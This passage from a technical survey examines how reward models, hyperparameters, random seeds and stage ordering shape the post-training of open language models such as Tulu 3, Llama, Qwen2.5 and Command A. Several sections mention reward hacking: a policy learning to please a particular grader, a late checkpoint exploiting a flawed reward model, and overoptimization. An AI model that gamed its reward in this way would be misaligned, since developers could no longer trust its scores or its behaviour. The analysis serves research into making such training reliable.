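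None of these experiments tests several reward models under both offline and online training. They measure the overall effect of switching from offline to online training, which is large, but not whether that effect depends on the reward model.

### The starting policy

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) found in *DR Tulu* that a policy can earn more reward than another and still be worse. They used a version of GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. The rewards were grades from a language model, which scored each report against a rubric, a list of criteria for the question. This grader took the place of a trained reward model.

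They ran this training from several starting policies with the same data and hyperparameters. One was Qwen3-8B without further preparation, and the others had first been trained on varying amounts of example research sessions produced by GPT-5. The unprepared model reached the highest reward during training but did much worse on the final tests than the model trained on all the examples, and also did worse than the one trained on only 5% of them. It also made far more searches.

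Shao and colleagues suggest three possible causes:

- The final tests used other rubrics, some written by experts, which may have covered qualities that the training rubrics left out.
- They also used other graders, so the policy may have learned to please the training grader in particular.
- A weak policy may write only poor reports at first. The grader then has no real differences in quality to reward and may favour superficial ones.

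The third cause would be an interaction that makes benchmark scores less predictive, because the same grader would be reliable with one starting policy and misleading with another. The researchers did not test this cause separately.

*Tulu 3* reports a similar pattern where the reward can't be biased in this way, because its final stage of training rewards answers that a program has verified as correct. A weaker starting policy reached the same training reward on mathematics problems as a stronger one, but it moved further from its starting point in KL divergence and usually scored lower on the test problems. So a flawed grader can't be the only reason for the mismatch. A policy can also learn to succeed on its training prompts in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones.

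When Shao and colleagues kept the starting policy fixed, higher training reward usually came with better test results. Training reward is therefore useful for tracking runs that share a starting policy, but it is a poor way to choose between starting policies.

They also changed the reward while keeping the starting model fixed. After 1,000 steps, the policy trained with GPT-4.1-mini as grader and GPT-4.1 as rubric writer averaged 59.6. The policy trained with the much weaker Qwen3-8B in both roles averaged 58.3. Both were well above the starting model's 53.9. Training the GPT-graded policy beyond 1,000 steps eventually raised its average to 65.6, so longer training added more than four times as much as the stronger grader and rubric writer had.

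*RLSR* (2025) shows how much the starting model can affect the result. Its reward measures how closely a response resembles a human-written answer. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, reinforcement learning alone raised a pretrained Llama model's score only from 18.0 to 20.6. Imitation training instead raised it to 58.4, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 62.7. Doing imitation training first therefore added 42 points to the score after reinforcement learning, while switching to another measure of resemblance added 3 more, bringing it to 65.8.

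### β, learning rate and training length

Before settling on a recipe, Tulu 3 tested several settings on one dataset, UltraFeedback, with a starting policy that averaged 55.7. Most runs used length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-probabilities by its token count, so their β values are much larger than the usual 0.1.

| β | Learning rate | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
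| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

With the data and labels fixed, the best setting scored 10.5 points higher than the worst. Few developers would keep the worst setting, because it left the policy well below its starting score. But changes that a developer might easily make also affected the score. At β = 5, cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its value raised the score by 2.7 points, and stopping after one pass raised it by 3.9. Both gains are larger than the range between Ivison and colleagues' reward models.

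The same experiments included ordinary DPO, which scored 55.2, and PPO, which scored 54.5 with β = 0.0325 and 55.5 with β = 0.05. Length-normalised DPO scored highest, but it had six attempts, while PPO had two and ordinary DPO had one. If the researchers had tried it only with β = 2, it would have ranked last.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, they tried two mixes of preference data with different learning rates:

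| Learning rate | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Lead of mix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.7 | 71.1 | −1.6 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.2 | 74.4 | +3.2 |

This reversal is like the one in the invented example. Someone who tested only the higher learning rate would have rejected mix 2, which gave the better policy when each mix was trained at its own best setting. The experiment compared datasets rather than reward models, but changing the reward model also changes the labels in DPO, so a ranking of reward models could reverse in the same way.

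### One setting for all, or a search for each

One reason to expect such reversals in PPO is that larger scores act like a smaller β. Suppose two reward models rank every response identically, but the second model's scores are spread 1.54 times as widely. At β = 0.05, the second model trains the policy as if β were 0.0325. In the Tulu 3 runs, that change in β coincided with a loss of one point. The loss may have been noise, but a real loss of that size would be enough to reorder most of the reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment.

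Ivison and colleagues found that the best β depended on the reward model. Even when all scores are on a common scale, a reward model with rare but severe errors may need a higher β than the others.

A separate search for each reward model avoids this problem, but its ranking may not hold for somebody who reuses one fixed recipe.

Trying more hyperparameter settings also raises the best score by chance. If the settings make no real difference and the results vary randomly with standard deviation σ, the best of two runs is on average 0.56σ above the mean and the best of six is 1.27σ above it. Malik and colleagues' two pairs of identically configured reward models suggest a σ of roughly 0.8 points. A reward model with six attempts would then score about half a point higher on average than an equally good one with two, so a fair comparison requires the same number of attempts for every reward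 model.

The choice of checkpoint has similar effects. Ivison and colleagues found that the best checkpoint differed from one test to another. The *Tulu 3* researchers chose their final 8-billion-parameter policy for its results on mathematics and instruction following. That policy scored 87.6% on the GSM8K mathematics test, while other runs reached 89.4% but tended to do worse elsewhere.

Lanchantin and colleagues instead scored checkpoints on separate prompts with Athene-RM-8B, the reward model used in training, and chose the one with the highest length-adjusted score. If a reward model is vulnerable to overoptimization, this rule can favour a late checkpoint that has learned to exploit it. Choosing by test results would select an earlier checkpoint and hide the weakness. Lanchantin and colleagues' rule therefore penalises flawed reward models more heavily, and the ranking of reward models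 can change with how checkpoints are chosen.

Researchers also seldom vary PPO's value function. *Tulu 3* got better results in training on verified mathematics answers when the value function started as a copy of a reward model than when it started as a copy of the policy. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't show, that the value function contributed to the poor results of Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models.

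### Random seeds

Two runs with identical settings still differ, because the random seed determines the order of the data and, in some methods, the initial values of new parameters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this by repeating a fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed. The usual error bars cover only the variance from the limited number of test questions. The variance between runs was about twice as large, so error bars that cover both would be about 1.7 times as wide.

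If Frick and colleagues' DPO runs varied in the same proportion, the standard error of each Arena score would rise from about 5 points to about 9. The 31-point gap between the policies trained with the two InternLM reward models would still be about two and a half standard errors of the difference, so it could probably still be distinguished from noise, but most gaps between policies with adjacent ranks could not.

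How much results vary between seeds depends on the pipeline. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated every stage of five training sequences on three models with three seeds each. The typical standard deviation of its measure of political agreement ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. When GRPO followed DPO, the effect depended on the model and the metric, so developers can't assume that the earlier DPO stage will make the final result more stable.

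Scores can also vary when the same model is tested again. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested the same trained models with ten seeds on a tool-use benchmark. Scores for single requests were stable, but those for longer conversations varied by up to about 3%, because a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation.

Noise is a bigger problem for interactions than for main effects. In a two-by-two experiment with one run per cell, if σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs, the average effect of the pipeline has a standard error of σ. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is 2σ. With σ = 0.8, an interaction of two points reaches twice its standard error only with three runs per cell, or 12 runs. An interaction of one point, which could still reorder many good reward models,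 would require 44 runs.

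## How large open models combine these methods

Most developers who release large models use both DPO and reinforcement learning, along with imitation training and often rejection sampling, and they may use one reward model for several of these steps. Their technical reports show where they use reward models, but this evidence is only observational, because the reports describe the final pipeline without showing how the trained model would have differed with another reward model.

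### Llama 2, Llama 3 and Tulu 3

For the chat version of Llama 2, Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that both were initialized from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would start with the same knowledge. Annotators compared new responses every week, and Meta kept updating the reward models so that they stayed accurate on the latest chat model's responses.

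Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version of the chat model, then added PPO on top of the rejection-sampled checkpoint. It applied rejection sampling only to the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on that model's selected responses, so the reward models influenced the smaller models indirectly through those responses.

Meta trained the third version only on the highest-scoring responses from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta fixed this by adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data.

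Llama 3 went through six rounds, with a reward model built on the pretrained checkpoint instead of a chat model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the main steps of a round:

1. Meta trains the reward model on all the human comparisons collected so far.
2. The latest chat model writes 10 to 30 responses per prompt, and the reward model picks the best.
3. Meta fine-tunes the pretrained model on these responses and other data.
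4. It then runs DPO, mainly on the newest human comparisons, with β = 0.1.

People labelled most of the DPO pairs, so the reward model's influence came mainly through the examples it chose for Llama 3 to imitate. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially in following precise instructions.

Meta also used the reward model to filter training data. It counted a sample as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama 3 checkpoint gave it the maximum score. The two methods often disagreed, and Meta accepted either one because this recovered the most good data in its tests. A different scorer would therefore have produced noticeably different training data, though not necessarily a much better or worse model.

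*Tulu 3* used a simpler sequence of imitation, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The last stage still used PPO, but the reward came from a program that checked the policy's answers, not from a learned reward model. Ai2 followed the same order in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), where the last stage for the 32-billion-parameter model used mathematics problems and prompts with checkable constraints.

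### DPO before or after online training

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes two training stages, DPO and then GRPO, divided according to what a reward model can score. For DPO, the developers used mathematics, code, logic and instruction-following tasks, and identified good responses by running programs or matching answers. This gave about 150,000 training pairs. For GRPO, they used a learned reward model to score qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness.

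This reward model was trained on responses from checkpoints at various stages of imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning, using the same prompts as GRPO. It was therefore far better matched to the policy's responses than a downloaded reward model would have been.

The developers trained first on prompts whose responses received widely varying scores. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that low reward variance slows training. This order could also prioritize prompts where the reward model makes large errors, because those errors make scores vary too.

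Qwen2.5's developers also used reward models before post-training, to filter synthetic text for pretraining. Replacing the reward model only in GRPO would not remove the effects of that filtering.

Meta reversed the order for Llama 4 Maverick, using light imitation training first, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta chose this order because, according to its *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), too much imitation training and DPO can restrict exploration during reinforcement learning and lower accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta removed more than half of the imitation data because it was too easy, and repeatedly filtered the prompts during reinforcement learning to keep those of medium or high difficulty. The final DPO stage dealt with remaining problems in response quality. Meta does not say what supplied the rewards.

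Other developers differ on the order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, as imitation, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Ai2 kept DPO before reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains at every stage. This doesn't refute Meta's claim, since another order could still have produced a better model.

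The order of DPO and reinforcement learning also changes the reward model's role. If DPO comes first, it determines which responses the policy produces at the start of reinforcement learning, and therefore the initial reward variance. Running DPO last can remove habits the policy learned from an online reward, or add new ones.

### What has replaced PPO and learned rewards

Developers of large open models have largely replaced PPO with methods that don't use a value function. Qwen2.5, DeepSeek V3 and V3.2, Olmo 3 and Ministral 3 were all trained with GRPO or a variant of it. *WildTrace* (2026) calls GRPO widely used and attributes its efficiency to the lack of a value function. In their seventeen PPO runs, Malik and colleagues therefore tested an algorithm that many newer pipelines no longer use.

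The source of the reward has also changed. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), Lambert and Timbers date the shift to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, which made large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the main part of post-training. R1's developers began with a small amount of imitation learning, used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, fine-tuned it on selected responses and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

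Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs. It built them with Delta Learning, which takes the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so no reward model has to score them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the last stage used verifiable rewards on about 105,000 prompts and had no KL penalty. For the conversational version, Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 added pairs that a GPT model had judged.

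Verifiers are of little use for open questions, so Mistral used rubrics for them when training its Ministral 3 reasoning models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes two stages of GRPO, first on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and then on general chat and instructions. In the second stage, a language model checks each response against the criteria in a rubric, and the reward is the share of criteria the response meets.

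A judge of this kind still makes errors. Suppose four responses to a prompt each meet four of five criteria, but the judge wrongly credits the last one with all five. The rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. In the standard form of GRPO, the last response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if it had met all five. Accuracy on preference pairs wouldn't directly measure how often this happens, because this judge never compares two responses.

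Mistral still uses a learned reward model in its final training stage. In its version of online DPO, the current policy writes two responses, and a language model fine-tuned on preference data predicts which is better. The policy then learns from the predicted probability instead of a fixed winner. Mistral reports that this matched human preferences significantly better than either imitation alone or offline DPO.

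Using probabilities limits the damage from uncertain judgments. If the reward model gives the worse response a 52% chance of winning, training with probabilities at β = 0.1 moves the odds towards that response by a factor of about 2.2 at the optimum:

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.52}{0.48}\right)\approx 2.2$$

If the loss treated one response as the certain winner, it would keep falling as the odds of that response rose, and the odds would stop rising only when training ended. Even if the loss uses the reward model's probabilities instead, a reward model that gives the worse response a 90% chance of winning can do great harm, so the probabilities have to be well calibrated. Mistral adjusts the reward model's temperature for this reason.

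Two of Mistral's rules also limit what the reward model can affect. A response that repeats itself endlessly loses, no matter how the reward model would have scored it. For the reasoning models, Mistral removes the reasoning before scoring, so the score depends only on the final answer.

Some developers in 2026 don't use a reward model to train the final model at all. They train separate specialists, such as one for mathematics and one for coding, and then teach a single student to imitate them. Lambert and Timbers call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes its own responses, and training minimises

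$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{student}}}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

with the specialist for that kind of prompt as the teacher. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, that token adds 1.6 to the loss. A reward model's errors could still reach the student, but only through a teacher that had learned them.

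Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 introduced this method in January 2026 with about six teachers. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten, and Nvidia ran the process twice. For V3.2, DeepSeek had instead combined six specialists through imitation and then a mixed round of GRPO.

Lambert and Timbers note that not every laboratory has adopted distillation from several teachers. Kimi K2.5's training went from text-only imitation to joint reinforcement learning on text and images. GLM-5 had separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general tasks. Many general tasks have no answer that a program can check, so GLM-5's last stage probably relied on a judge or learned reward model, but Lambert and Timbers don't say so in their survey.

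The table summarises the learned reward models' part in the recipes above.

| Model | Order of stages | Use of a learned reward model | Its base model | Retrained between rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Imitation, rejection sampling, later also PPO | Selects responses and supplies PPO's reward | Chat checkpoints | Yes, as comparisons arrived |
| Llama 3 | Rejection sampling, imitation and DPO, six times | Selects responses and filters data | Pretrained checkpoint | Yes |
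| Tulu 3 | Imitation, DPO, PPO | Doesn't supply the final stage's reward | | |
| Qwen2.5 | Imitation, DPO, GRPO | Filters data and supplies GRPO's reward | Not stated | No schedule given |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Imitation, online reinforcement learning, DPO | Not stated | | |
| Olmo 3 Think | Imitation, DPO, variant of GRPO | None in the stages described above | | |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | Imitation, GRPO, online DPO | Compares responses for online DPO | Not named with the recipe | Not stated |

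Where a verifier supplies the reward, a reward model's ability to recognise a correct solution no longer matters directly. A learned reward model still matters for choosing data and for open-ended conversation. A benchmark score averaged over mathematics, safety and chat may therefore give weight to skills that a particular pipeline doesn't need from its reward model.

### Command A, stage by stage

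*Command A* (2025) gives one of the more detailed accounts of a mixed pipeline. Its developer, Cohere, trained a single model in some stages and six specialist models in others, then merged the specialists by combining their parameters.

1. **Instruction training.** Cohere fine-tuned the pretrained model on example answers and then trained it on preference pairs. Annotators rated two responses per prompt and often rewrote the better one. Cohere also had recent checkpoints write new responses, scored them with its reward models, and used the scores to choose examples for imitation and build preference pairs. It then retrained the policy and repeated the process.
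2. **Six imitation specialists.** These covered code, safety, retrieval of documents, mathematics, multilingual tasks and general work with long texts. Cohere merged them into one model.
3. **Six reinforcement learning specialists.** Each started from the merged model. Mathematics and code had verifiable rewards, while safety and multilingual tasks had preference pairs. Cohere merged these specialists too.
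4. **Polishing.** Cohere first fine-tuned the merged model on best-of-N responses. It then alternated between offline preference training and online reinforcement learning until human preference for the model stopped improving.

Cohere used its reward model for online training, data filtering and evaluation. It trained this model with the Bradley-Terry method in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples that a group of other reward models had relabelled, then on about 350,000 higher-quality ones. A second pass over the same data made performance collapse, which Cohere attributes to memorisation. The final reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench and 72.3% on RMB.

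Cohere says it trained the reward models for refining samples on its most recent Command A checkpoints, so it updated them as the policy changed. It used the human preference pairs for instruction following to train both the policy and the reward model.

For most reinforcement learning, whether offline or online, Cohere used an algorithm called Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG). With two responses per prompt, its loss is

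$$\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big)\Big)^2$$

The loss is zero when the policy has changed the log-odds between the two responses by the score gap divided by β, as it has at the KL-penalised optimum. Offline training with CoPG therefore passes errors in the size of the scores on to the policy, while offline DPO would discard them. At β = 0.5, scoring the better response 1.5 too high would multiply its odds over the other response by an extra factor of about 20.

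### How errors could pass from stage to stage

Cohere doesn't trace its reward model's errors through the pipeline, so their effects are a matter of inference from how the stages work.

Errors in data selection are the hardest to notice later. If the reward model overrates confident answers, cautious ones are left out of the examples the model learns to imitate, and someone inspecting the finished dataset sees nothing obviously wrong. Meta documented a case of flawed selection in Llama 3, where it at first kept only coding examples that a language-model judge gave full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed.

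In preference pairs, a scoring error produces a wrong label. Cohere's reward model would be unlikely to catch the annotators' mistakes, since it was trained on the same comparisons. Online training adds the risk of overoptimization.

An invented example shows how these effects can build up. A policy answers with a bulleted list 20% of the time and with plain text otherwise. People prefer plain text in 60% of comparisons, but the reward model scores every list 0.1 higher. The example assumes that all other differences between responses are negligible, and that each stage reaches its optimum and uses the previous stage's policy as its reference model.

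| After this stage | Share of lists |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% |
| Imitation of the reward model's best-of-four choices | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with the same reward model, β = 0.05 | 91% |
| DPO on human comparisons of lists and plain text, β = 0.1 | 16% |

Best-of-four selects a list whenever at least one of the four samples is a list, which happens 59% of the time. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4. It would have raised the share of lists to only 65% if it had started from the original policy. The earlier selection made the later error worse, and the KL penalty did not reverse this because it was measured from a policy that already produced lists more often than the original.

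After the final DPO stage, the policy writes slightly fewer lists than it did at the start, so someone who looked only at the finished policy might conclude that the reward model had done no harm. If the last stage had instead used a verifier that checks only correctness, the share of lists would have stayed at 91%, because lists and plain text would have earned the same reward. The reward model and its accuracy are the same in both pipelines.

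Merging can hide errors too. If a poor reward model has damaged one specialist, the developer can give that specialist less weight, and the merged model may still do well. Cohere values this ability to rebalance skills without further training, but it makes the final model's performance weaker evidence of the reward model's quality.

Human checks between stages make a lasting error less likely. Cohere stopped polishing when human preference levelled off, and those human comparisons should have exposed any failure that annotators could see. Annotators would have been less likely to notice a rare factual error or a style they overrated.

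### The missing swap experiment

None of these developers appears to have published an experiment that repeats a complete mixed pipeline with a different reward model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* comes closest, concluding that reward-model benchmarks don't accurately predict the results of reinforcement learning. It bases this on repeated experiments but doesn't give their results, so readers can't tell how many reward models Qwen's developers compared or what else changed.

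*Llama 2* claims nearly the opposite, that improving the reward model directly improves the chat model when everything else is equal. Both claims could be right, because they concern different measures of a reward model. Meta tested its reward models on new human comparisons from its own annotation programme, while Qwen's developers were writing about public benchmarks with responses from other models.

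Meta's tests also show that a single accuracy figure can be a poor summary. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where the annotators found one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they saw almost no difference. Meta considered accuracy on the clearer pairs more important for improving the policy. Its successive chat models also had more prompts and newer data, so their progress can't show how much the better reward models contributed.

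Comparing finished models from different developers doesn't solve this problem. Command A's reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench and Qwen2.5's scored 91.6%, but the two policies also differ in size, pretraining, data, algorithms and use of verifiers. A developer with more money can afford to improve both the reward model and everything else. This alone could make reward-model scores correlate with the quality of finished models across developers, even if swapping the reward models wouldn't affect that quality.

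Developers also adapt the pipeline to the reward model they have. They tune β, add rules such as Mistral's penalty for endless responses, and collect new comparisons where the policy has gone wrong. A model's success may be due as much to these adjustments as to the reward model. Most published recipes are ones that worked, and Lambert notes that little has been published on how to choose a reward model even for rejection sampling.

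A full test would be expensive because it would need at least eight runs of the pipeline, one for each way of assigning two reward models to three uses (data selection, DPO pairs and online rewards). Researchers could run a cheaper test with OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, because their developers released checkpoints from the intermediate stages. They could start from the same checkpoint and change only the reward model in the next stage. This would measure the effect of the reward model at that stage, and continuing through the remaining stages would show whether the difference lasted. It would not show how another reward model would have changed the data in earlier stages.
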